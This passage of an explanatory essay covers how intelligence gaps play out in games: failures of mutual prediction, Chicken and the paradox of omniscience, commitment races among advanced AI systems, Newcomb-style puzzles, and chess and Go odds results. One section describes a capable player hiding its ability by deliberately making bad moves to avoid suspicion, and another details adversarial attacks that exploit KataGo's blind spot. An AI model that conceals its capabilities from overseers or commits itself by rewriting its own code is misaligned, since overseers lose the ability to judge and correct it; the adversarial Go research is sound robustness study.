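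After any number of rounds, there are finitely many possible histories of play, so a given way of learning can produce only finitely many forecasts. But the players' tastes can take any value within a range. The chance that a forecast makes a player exactly indifferent between moves is therefore zero, so players who care only about the current round never choose their moves at random. If both could predict the other's move, the one about to lose would switch. So at least one of them makes a bad prediction in every round.

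Foster and Young needed a longer proof for players who also care about later rounds, because such players might follow more complicated strategies. Each player can guarantee an average of about 0 by tossing a fair coin. Since one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, neither can expect much more than this if both predict well. Neither can then make a predictable move, because the other would exploit it. Both would have to choose at random for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact indifference that has zero probability.

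The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The game is close to a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the moves.
- Nature draws each player's payoffs once, at random, from a continuous range, and only that player learns them.
- The players always choose whatever they expect to score most, and later rounds count for less than earlier ones.
- They learn only from the moves they see.

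Under these conditions, if the range of possible payoffs is small enough, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. The failure need not happen in every round, but it keeps happening in a significant share of them.

An earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer seems to conflict with this. They proved that rational players learn to predict each other if each one's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is using. Nachbar argued that this condition is hard to meet. For example, suppose each player believes that the other tosses a biased coin to choose each move, and tries to estimate the bias. Each will then nearly always have a single best move and play it for certain, so both beliefs are false.

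Play may still look regular to an outside observer. In matching pennies, if each player responds only to how often the other has shown heads so far, the overall frequencies approach equilibrium, even though both players keep mispredicting the next move.

The theorem applies when both players are perfectly rational, so it doesn't rule out a smarter player predicting a weaker one who plays by habit. The failure of prediction also depends on each player pursuing even the smallest expected gain. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small, two players who toss fair coins each give up very little, and each can correctly predict that the other will show heads half the time.

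## Games in which knowing more can cost the smarter player

Here, a "smarter" player is one who predicts the opponent better, or has more computation or memory for doing so. In a two-player zero-sum game, seeing the opponent's move in advance never hurts. Even if the opponent knows their move will be seen, the most they can do is choose the move whose best reply scores least, and that reply still earns the player at least the value of the game. But when the players also share an interest, such as avoiding a crash, an opponent may be able to exploit a player who always finds the best reply.

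### Chicken against a driver who can foresee

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The table lists the drivers' scores for each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the first driver's score first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

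A driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight, and to go straight if the other swerves. If neither can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time. Swerving then earns 3 or 2, and going straight earns 4 or 1, so either choice averages 2.5.

Now suppose the first driver can foresee the second driver's choice, and the second driver knows it. If the second driver swerves, the first will go straight, and the second gets 2. If the second driver goes straight, the first will swerve, and the second gets 4. The second driver therefore goes straight, and the first gets 2. That is no more than any driver can guarantee by swerving, and half a point less than in the match between two ordinary drivers.

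In *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, Brams (2007) uses game theory to ask how an all-knowing or all-powerful being would fare against an ordinary person. He calls the result in Chicken the paradox of omniscience. It depends on both one driver's foresight and the other driver's awareness of it. If the second driver is unaware, he or she may swerve out of caution, and the driver with foresight then gets 4.

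There are 78 essentially different games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. In a chapter of the book, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds that Chicken and five others produce the paradox in full, with the ordinary player getting their best outcome and the omniscient one doing worse. In two more, the ordinary player gets only the second-best outcome, although another outcome would be better for both. The following game has this structure, with the foreseer's score first:

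| | Opponent hands over a job | Opponent keeps the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseer plays fair | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Foreseer cheats | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

If the opponent hands over the job, the foreseer's best reply is to cheat. The opponent knows this and keeps the job, so the foreseer gets 2 instead of the 3 that an honest partner could have earned.

Brams tries to resolve the paradox by letting players change their moves after the first choice. Suppose the foreseer has swerved and the opponent has gone straight, so they score 2 and 4 respectively. The foreseer can switch to going straight, which would leave both with 1. The opponent then does better by swerving, which gives the foreseer 4. But the opponent could do the same, so the advantage goes to whoever is quicker or can hold out longer. This approach may suit a slow dispute between governments better than two cars. Jordan (2023), in *Game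 theory and omniscience*, disagrees and argues that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games".

### The power to bind oneself

The second driver wins at Chicken because the driver who foresees the decision to go straight treats it as settled. An ordinary player can get the same advantage by giving up the freedom to choose. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that intelligence, debating skill, wealth and physical strength are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining and often do harm. A bargainer may instead gain the power to restrain an opponent by making a binding commitment.

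In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000 including the forfeit, so he would rather walk away. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the seller has to accept that price, even if the seller is a much better negotiator.

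The seller could undermine this tactic by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that the seller would find it too costly to bring them all into the negotiation.

Some people get the same advantage without planning it. A man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to succeed if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn person. Schelling also notes that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone who isn't intelligent enough to understand it.

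Schelling writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the book that founded game theory, but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

Extra computing power can also cost a player money directly. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent can take either a large box alone or the large box and a small one. The small box contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

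| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some decision theories recommend taking only the large box, because a good predictor rewards agents who reason that way. In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version that causes trouble for such theories, now known as "agent simulates predictor". The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, and the reasoning goes as follows:

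1. The agent runs the predictor's entire program and learns whether the large box is full.
2. The contents now look fixed. If the box is full, taking both earns $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both earns $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it knows the agent's decision rule and how much computing power the agent has. It works through the first two steps in general terms and concludes that the agent will take both.
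4. The predictor leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A weaker agent that can't simulate the predictor gets $1,000,000 if the predictor correctly predicts that it will take only the large box. The stronger agent simulates the predictor with perfect accuracy but earns $999,000 less.

Vladimir Slepnev turned this into a contest between programs that search for mathematical proofs. The agent can search through much longer proofs than the predictor, but the predictor starts from stronger axioms, which let it prove that the agent's axioms never lead to a false conclusion. The predictor can therefore draw conclusions about the agent's whole search without repeating it. If the two swap axioms and search limits, the agent takes one box and gets the million.

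*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the same problem with a simpler game, also devised by Slepnev. A person and a program that can perfectly simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person reasons that the program will foresee her choice and write whatever number earns it the most, so she writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1, so she gets $9 and it gets $1.

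She only needs to know that the program predicts well and replies with whatever earns it most, not how it works. If she is wrong, writing 9 is a bad choice. Suppose an opponent who couldn't predict her would write 5. Writing 5 would then earn her $5 against either kind of opponent, while writing 9 would earn $9 against a predictor and nothing against the other kind. Writing 9 is better only if she thinks the chance of facing a predictor is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

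### Committing first

The smarter player could use Schelling's tactic too. A foreseer who locks the steering wheel before the other driver decides gets 4 instead of 2, but only if the other driver notices the lock in time, understands it and believes it can't be undone. Schelling points out that a person who can't receive messages has an advantage here, because no one can deter them by announcing a commitment.

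If both players can commit, they may race to do so. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. In chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it without knowing that the other has, they crash. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit early, before thinking carefully about which commitments are wise.

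The risk is easy to calculate in Chicken. Suppose a driver who hasn't committed will see the other's commitment and swerve, and two uncommitted drivers both swerve. If the other driver commits with probability $c$, then committing earns an average of

$$4(1-c) + c = 4 - 3c$$

and waiting earns

$$3(1-c) + 2c = 3 - c$$

Committing is better whenever $c$ is below 1/2. If each driver commits half the time, they crash in a quarter of their meetings. A worse crash makes committing less attractive. If a crash scored −100 instead of 1, committing would be better only when $c$ was below 1/103, or about 1 percent.

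The outcome of a race to commit depends on how much each player has learned about the other's commitments before choosing, not only on who moves first. A smarter player who learns of a commitment early may therefore have to give way, like the driver in a game of chicken who sees that the other has no steering wheel.

Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with advanced AI systems. In one of his examples, two such systems each commit to punishing bullies, but they define a fair division differently and so disagree about what counts as bullying. When they meet, their commitments lock them into a war. One objection is that intelligent systems would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early could make them act before they have thought enough to see it. Another is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that an AI system could bind itself much more easily than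 a person can, by changing its own code, though he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

A player might solve this problem by making a commitment before predicting what the other side will do, so that the other side's threats can't influence it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

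### Hiding the ability

In Chicken, foresight helps a driver as long as the other driver doesn't know about it. Suppose the second driver believes the first is ordinary, and so swerves half the time. The foreseer goes straight when the second driver swerves, for 4 points, and swerves when the second driver goes straight, for 2. The foreseer therefore averages 3 points, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary driver and 2 for a foreseer whose ability is known.

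The secret is hard to keep in repeated play. Two ordinary drivers who each swerve half the time make the same choice in about half the rounds, but a foreseer never makes the same choice as the opponent. The chance that two ordinary drivers choose differently ten times in a row is only 1 in 1,024. To avoid suspicion, the foreseer would have to make some bad replies on purpose, including a few that end in a crash.

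Hiding also doesn't help in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can read the agent's code. The agent would have to avoid running the simulation, and the predictor would have to know this.

### Choosing a rule in advance

A player can also refuse to give in as a matter of policy. In what Soares and Fallenstein call policy selection, the agent chooses the best overall rule for responding to what it might observe, then follows that rule even when another action looks better at the time.

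In one example of blackmail, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher can predict the agent's response and will release the virus only if the agent is likely to pay. Once the virus is out, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so an agent that reasons this way becomes a target and loses $100 million. An agent that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus.

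The rule works because the blackmailer's decision depends on it. Against someone who misjudges the agent, or who releases the virus anyway, refusing costs an extra $50 million. In the number game, the program could refuse to accept less than $5. If the person knew this, she would do best to write 5. But if she knew only that the program predicted well, she would still write 9, and the program's refusal would cost it $1 and her $9.

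It is also hard to write such a rule into a general theory of decisions. The program that writes 1 in the number game uses updateless decision theory, which selects policies. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein study, the program searches for a proof that one of its policies leads to a good outcome. It can prove that the person writes 9, so writing 1 looks like the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no satisfactory theory yet explains how an agent should reason about what would have happened if its own program had given a different answer.

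Timing can also defeat a policy. Suppose the blackmailer copies the agent's code before the agent can change it. An agent that considers only what its actions cause will reason that changing itself now can't affect a prediction based on the old copy, so it leaves itself unchanged and pays when the demand comes.

### Many stable ways to divide the gains

When players meet repeatedly, many different arrangements are stable because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest average score the opponent can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In Chicken the floor is 2, because a player can always guarantee at least that much by swerving. The folk theorem states that in an endless match between patient players, any achievable pair of average scores above both floors can result from an equilibrium.

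In Chicken, the two scores add up to 6 unless there is a crash. The drivers can therefore divide the 6 points in any way that gives each at least 2. For example, suppose that in nine rounds out of ten the smarter driver swerves while the other goes straight, and in the tenth both swerve. The smarter driver averages

$$\frac{9 \times 2 + 3}{10} = 2.1$$

and the other driver averages 3.9.

The smarter driver could gain a point by going straight in a round when both should swerve. The other driver would then go straight in every later round, limiting the smarter one to 2 points a round. This loses the smarter driver 0.1 points a round, which cancels the gain after ten rounds and leaves a net loss after that. If the other driver breaks the arrangement, the smarter one can punish in the same way.

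The reverse arrangement, with 3.9 for the smarter driver, is just as stable. Both drivers can calculate all the possible divisions, but they can't determine from the calculation which one to choose. Schelling similarly argued that wherever two bargainers settle, at least one would have accepted less rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. Custom, reputation or an early commitment may decide who gets more.

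### How a larger memory moves the floor

A large enough memory advantage can change which divisions are stable. Neyman and Spencer give a folk theorem for players whose memories differ by more than the exponential threshold described earlier. The smarter player can then predict nearly all the weaker player's moves, so the weaker player can no longer protect itself by randomizing. The weaker player's guaranteed payoff falls to the most it can secure by always making the same move. The smarter player's guaranteed payoff rises to what it can secure by seeing each of the opponent's moves in advance.

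This changes nothing in Chicken. The weaker driver can still guarantee a payoff of 2 by always swerving, and can hold the smarter driver to at most 2 by always going straight.

The floors do change in games where being unpredictable protects a player. Suppose two players can split 4 points each round if both name the same split, such as 3 and 1. Otherwise, they play matching pennies for 1 point, and naming a split counts as showing heads.

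| | Floors in Chicken (weaker, smarter) | Floors in the sharing game (weaker, smarter) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar memories | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Memory gap above the threshold | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

When the players have similar memories, each can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing coins, and every division of the 4 points is stable. When the gap in memory is large enough, the smarter player would win nearly every round of matching pennies and so won't settle for less than 1. The weaker player can then get at most 3 and may average a loss, but a 3–1 division in the weaker player's favor is still stable.

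These floors apply in the limit, as the weaker player's memory grows. A polynomial memory gap leaves them the same as for equal players.

### When a predictable opponent is safe

Outside zero-sum games, the threat of punishment can protect a player whose moves are predictable. In the example from Hubáček and colleagues mentioned earlier, two players cooperate in every round but the last, earning 3 points each per round. A player who breaks the agreement gets 6 points that round, but the other player then punishes the defector for the rest of the match, holding them to −3 points a round.

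In a match of 100 rounds, cooperating earns 3 points in each of the first 99, and the coin tosses in the last round average 0, for a total of 297. A player who breaks the agreement in the first round gets at most

$$6 - 99 \times 3 = -291$$

The best time to break it is the second-to-last round, but the player still only breaks even, gaining 3 points in that round and losing an average of 3 in the last. A smarter player can predict 99 of the opponent's 100 moves and gain nothing by doing so.

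Hubáček and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In long matches of fixed length, players need only a small, fixed amount of randomness if each has some equilibrium of the single-round game that gives them more than their floor. The opponent can then punish a player by taking away the difference. Zero-sum games have no such difference, because every equilibrium gives the players exactly the value of the game.

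The smarter player might doubt that the opponent will carry out the threat. In this example, punishing hurts the punisher as much as the offender, since both get −3. If each player expects the other to punish only when it benefits them, cooperation breaks down from the last round back to the first. In Chicken the threat is more believable, because a driver who punishes by going straight gets 4 as long as the other swerves. When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, a simple program that always punishes can be harder to exploit than a player who weighs the loss first, provided the opponent knows how the program works.

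## How far skill gaps carry in chess and Go

Nobody can play chess or Go perfectly, so a better player can have an edge at both. Each game also has a long record of results that we can use to measure how much a gap in skill is worth. Here, a smarter player is one who scores better against a wide range of opponents at the same game, whether through a better method or more computation.

### Elo ratings

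Chess players measure strength with a rating system that Arpad Elo proposed. A player's rating goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the opponent's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. For a gap of 400 points,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-1}} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

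| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Over 100 games, an expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

The Elo formula assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength. Every 400 points of difference in rating multiplies the expected ratio of two players' scores by ten. Suppose Ana outscores Ben by 10 to 1, and Ben outscores Carl by 10 to 1. Ana is then rated 800 points above Carl, and the formula predicts she will outscore him by 100 to 1, even if they have never met.

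Predictions like this fail completely in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player always throws rock, another always paper, and a third always scissors. The best Elo's system can do is rate all three equally and predict an even match between any two of them, although in each pairing the same player always wins.

### Is there a ceiling in chess?

In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* that computer chess ratings would soon level off, because nobody can do better than perfect play. He imagined a player, Alice, who makes a mistake on 1 percent of her moves and plays 50 moves a game. She averages one mistake every two games, so Felten assumed that half her games contain none. Against a perfect opponent, she averages half a point in those games and at worst loses all the others. She scores at least 0.25 points a game, which puts her at most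 about 200 rating points below perfect play. If each move instead has an independent 1 percent chance of being a mistake, about 61 percent of her games contain none and the gap is at most about 145 points.

Felten cited research by Ken Regan suggesting that perfect play would earn a rating of around 3600. He put Stockfish, the best program in his data, at about 3400 and thought that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, might be at 3500. The best programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so Felten expected them to reach the maximum rating within a few years.

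An International Master of correspondence chess replied that AlphaZero's results and new style of play were evidence against the idea that engines were already close to perfect. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, so he suggested testing engines more directly by having them play these positions without looking up the answers and counting their mistakes.

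Leading chess engines now draw with each other so often that match organisers start many games from openings that favour one side. In one match between the engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, the score was still level at game 51. Stockfish then pulled ahead as the openings became more unbalanced, because it won from the better positions more often than Leela did.

Draws also narrow rating gaps. Suppose two engines draw 90 games out of 100, and the better one wins eight of the rest and loses two. It has won four-fifths of the games that produced a winner, but its overall score of 53 percent puts it only 21 rating points ahead. Ratings can therefore level off while one engine is still clearly better than another in difficult positions.

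Perfect play also doesn't correspond to one fixed rating. In a drawn position, several moves may keep the draw, but some give the opponent many more chances to go wrong. Two perfect players who choose differently among these moves would draw with each other, but one could score much better than the other against ordinary opponents.

Below the ceiling, extra thinking time improves play fairly steadily. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), people usually play about 500 rating points better with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move than with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds. In a 60-move game, that is two hours each instead of five minutes, or 24 times as long. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 110 points on average, which gives an expected score of 0.65 against an otherwise equal player without the extra time.

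In 2021 Andy Jones found that extra computation gave a similar advantage to programs that taught themselves to play Hex on small boards. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games, until the programs reached perfect play and stopped improving.

### How many pieces is skill worth?

A handicap can measure a skill gap even when the stronger player would otherwise win every game. In chess, the stronger player gives "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a blogger rated about 1100, played against Stockfish with Stockfish giving odds, to test the idea that a much smarter AI could overcome any shortage of resources.

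Playing without its queen, the chess engine Stockfish couldn't reliably beat titotal. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports that when Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. Titotal won by trading most of the pieces evenly and reaching a simple endgame two pawns ahead.

Several readers objected that Stockfish is bad at giving odds. It looks for the move that works best against perfect replies, so it rarely plays risky moves that rely on a weak opponent blundering. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes endgames in which Stockfish moves its king away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which leaves its other pieces undefended and makes it easier for the opponent to win. The minimax strategies described earlier have the same weakness.

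Strong human players do much better at this. Commenters mention that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave away his queen in every game of a series on Chess.com and still reached a rating of 2500.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero have built versions for odds games, in which the engine starts with less material than its opponent. They designed these versions on the assumption that the opponent will play like a strong but fallible human. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that finding the best moves matters much less in such games than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to sacrifice even more material to create winning chances.

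The table lists some of Leela's results against masters. All the opponents are grandmasters except Levy Rozman, who holds the next title down, International Master.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Opponent's time | Score, opponent first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 7–3 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
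| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | A few minutes | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| Levy Rozman | Queen | 5 min + 3 s | 3–2 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen, but Xiong also gives up a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara won easily in March 2024 and Liang lost badly that December. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the program's improvement to a new neural network trained for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that an early version of that network had already beaten Lenderman. In three earlier matches at knight odds, the best result by any program against grandmasters was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

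Benjamin had much more time than the other players, while Leela took only a second or two per move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum post by Blass (2025), quotes the result from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds-playing versions of Leela. Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the developers let Leela examine 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it narrowly won the rest of the match, though Kaufman cautioned that this could be a coincidence. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost his much faster games the next day.

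In November 2025, players in Jerusalem with ratings between 1900 and 2463 played 31 slow games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its rooks (rook odds). Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human winner scored at least 97 percent on an accuracy measure that compares moves with an engine's choices. From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in slow games at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. In fast games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

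These results suggest that titotal's experiment is a poor guide to what skill can overcome. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports that a player needs a fast-game rating of 2767 on the website Lichess to break even against Leela when Leela plays without its queen and moves first. Titotal was rated about 1200 on the same scale. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that titotal would score about one point every 8,000 games. This is only a rough illustration, because nobody has tested the formula over so large a gap in odds games, but it is very different from the result against Stockfish.

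A large enough handicap still lets the weaker player win. Kaufman also reports that Rozman won narrowly with an extra queen and a little more time. In the contest that Xiong won, masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the same speed, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that nobody else broke even. Leela would generally allow a draw by repetition when it was far behind, but players had to finish ahead to win the prize. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

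Some players also keep the game from becoming complicated. In the discussion of Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, describes playing 14 fast games against Leela at rook odds, the same number as Nakamura. He drew five and lost nine. In the three draws he posted, he blocked the board with pawns and moved a piece back and forth until the game ended. Leela had few chances to use its greater skill in these positions.

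### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy stones. The usual handicap is to start the weaker player with extra stones on the board. In a personal estimate not based on a match, a commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* says that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, running on an ordinary computer, can give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game.

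KataGo's main developer explains in the same discussion how the engine learns to play against weaker opponents. In some training games, one side can search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides have this information. The stronger side learns to seek positions where the weaker one is likely to make mistakes, and the weaker side learns to keep the position simple. The same neural network plays both sides, so it soon learns to counter any trick that works too well.

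### Beating a superhuman Go engine

One researcher beat the Go program KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He used a method he had learned from a much weaker program.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs they call adversaries solely to beat KataGo. An adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, so it could predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. Training it took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

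Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, but lost all 1,000 test games once the researchers added a rule against passing too early.

The second adversary exploits a weakness in how KataGo evaluates ring-shaped groups. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

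| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions a move. Searching 10 million takes it over an hour per move on a good home computer. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97 to 72 percent, although each of those rates comes from just 50 games.

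By the Elo formula, a 97 percent score would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. But human amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo easily beats human professionals. If each player has only one rating, no set of ratings can fit all these results.

The researcher who gave KataGo nine stones studied the adversary's games and used the attack without a computer's help. He also won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other players have since used similar attacks against several other top Go engines. A weaker player can beat a much stronger one by learning a single flaw, if someone has found it and the stronger player keeps repeating it. KataGo does not adjust its play between games, whereas a person who had lost a few games this way would probably become suspicious of ring-shaped groups.

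### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where this attack was under way. Within months, KataGo could beat the original adversary nearly every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different form of the same attack to win 47 percent of games against the new version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

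Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they trained an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against the adversary, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which may be better at relating distant parts of the board. The table shows how new adversaries did when the defended engine examined 65,536 positions per move.

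| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| KataGo's own training, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used versions of the ring attack. To a human, the differences between versions are small and don't make the attack harder to stop. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91 percent of games against a version of KataGo from the end of 2023 that examined 512 positions a move, still enough for superhuman play.

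The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One adversary was trained with less than 5 percent as much computation as the engine from the nine-round defence. It won 81 percent of games against that engine when the engine examined 512 positions a move, but only 4 percent when the engine examined 4,096.

In the nine rounds of training, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 percent of the time. The next adversary then usually found another way to win, much like the predictors and evaders in Hibbard's version of matching pennies. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying problem, because an engine whose only opponent shares its blind spot may never learn about it.

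They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or letting the engine adapt while an opponent looks for a weakness. The newest version they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the same methods would beat a current one.

### Cycles among players

The adversary, KataGo and human amateurs form a cycle in which each beats one of the others and loses to the third. Klimenko and Klimenko found a similar cycle among chess engines in a 2021 rating list. Stockfish (ranked first) beat Fat Fritz (second), Fat Fritz beat Houdini (sixth), and Houdini beat Stockfish.

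Luck can easily produce a cycle like this when the players are close in strength. Suppose three players are equal and each pair plays a match that one of them must win. There are eight possible combinations of winners, and two of them are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is one in four. The 12 leading engines that Klimenko and Klimenko looked at form 220 groups of three. If all 12 were equal, we would expect about 55 cycles from luck alone.

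The engines weren't exactly equal, so luck would produce fewer cycles than that. Still, a single cycle is weak evidence unless each engine in it beats the next by a clear margin over many games. The cycle in Go is much stronger evidence, because the adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

In a 2020 paper, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues compared real-world games to spinning tops. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how much players of that skill beat each other in cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The top is widest in the middle and narrows to a point at perfect play, where all players get the same result against each other and so can't form a cycle.

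Wang and colleagues point out that this suggests cycles should be rare among players as strong as KataGo, yet they found a large one. The two findings may be compatible, because the adversary isn't a generally strong player. Czarnecki's picture may describe contests between players of similar all-round skill quite well, but leave out the danger from a specialist who is weak against everyone else.

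### Do players underestimate the skill above them?

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), follows Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who believes he has reached the top tier of chess, where players all know the same key ideas and differ only in style. Before a game against Mr. Assi, an International Master with a rating of at least 2400, Humman puts his chances at 40 percent. By the Elo formula, he would need a rating of about 2330 to have those chances. He loses and blames luck, without realising that Assi had held back to make the game last longer.

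Tessa, a young woman from the town, explains that a rating doesn't require chess skill to be a single quantity in a player's head. Two players differ in thousands of small ways, but the one who would find the better move in most positions will usually win. In her view, Elo ratings work because results are "mostly transitive", which people can check. Yudkowsky then uses the story to argue that people make Humman's mistake about superhuman AI.

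The odds matches support his point about chess. Leela beat most of the masters who took an extra rook against it in Jerusalem, though most people would once have thought it obvious that a master with that advantage could beat any opponent in a slow game. Kaufman writes that Nakamura expected the extra rook to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose by so much. If a player as strong as Nakamura can misjudge how much better than him an opponent can be, a club player probably can too.

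The attacks on KataGo only partly support Tessa's argument. She accepts that other International Masters might find Assi's weaknesses, but says this doesn't mean Humman could. Amateur Go players apparently couldn't find KataGo's weakness by themselves either, since nobody is known to have exploited it in the three years before Wang and colleagues did. Finding it took a program that could practise against a copy of KataGo, but people far below KataGo's level could then use it. Humman has no such method, so Tessa is right about him, but her argument doesn't show that a stronger player is safe when opponents can study a fixed copy of it.

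Some readers complained that Humman is too foolish to represent people who really disagree with Yudkowsky. Another reader replied that researchers at a leading AI company have made an argument very similar to one of Humman's, that people will always have something useful to offer a more capable partner.

How much a player could still improve also depends on the game. Humman's belief in a top tier would be correct for tic-tac-toe, where all careful players are equally good. When the best chess engines play each other from a balanced position, extra skill now rarely changes the result, but there is still plenty of room for improvement when one side starts without a rook. The Leela Chess Zero team expects its odds-playing versions to keep improving much faster than engines can at standard chess.

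## Competition outside fixed rules

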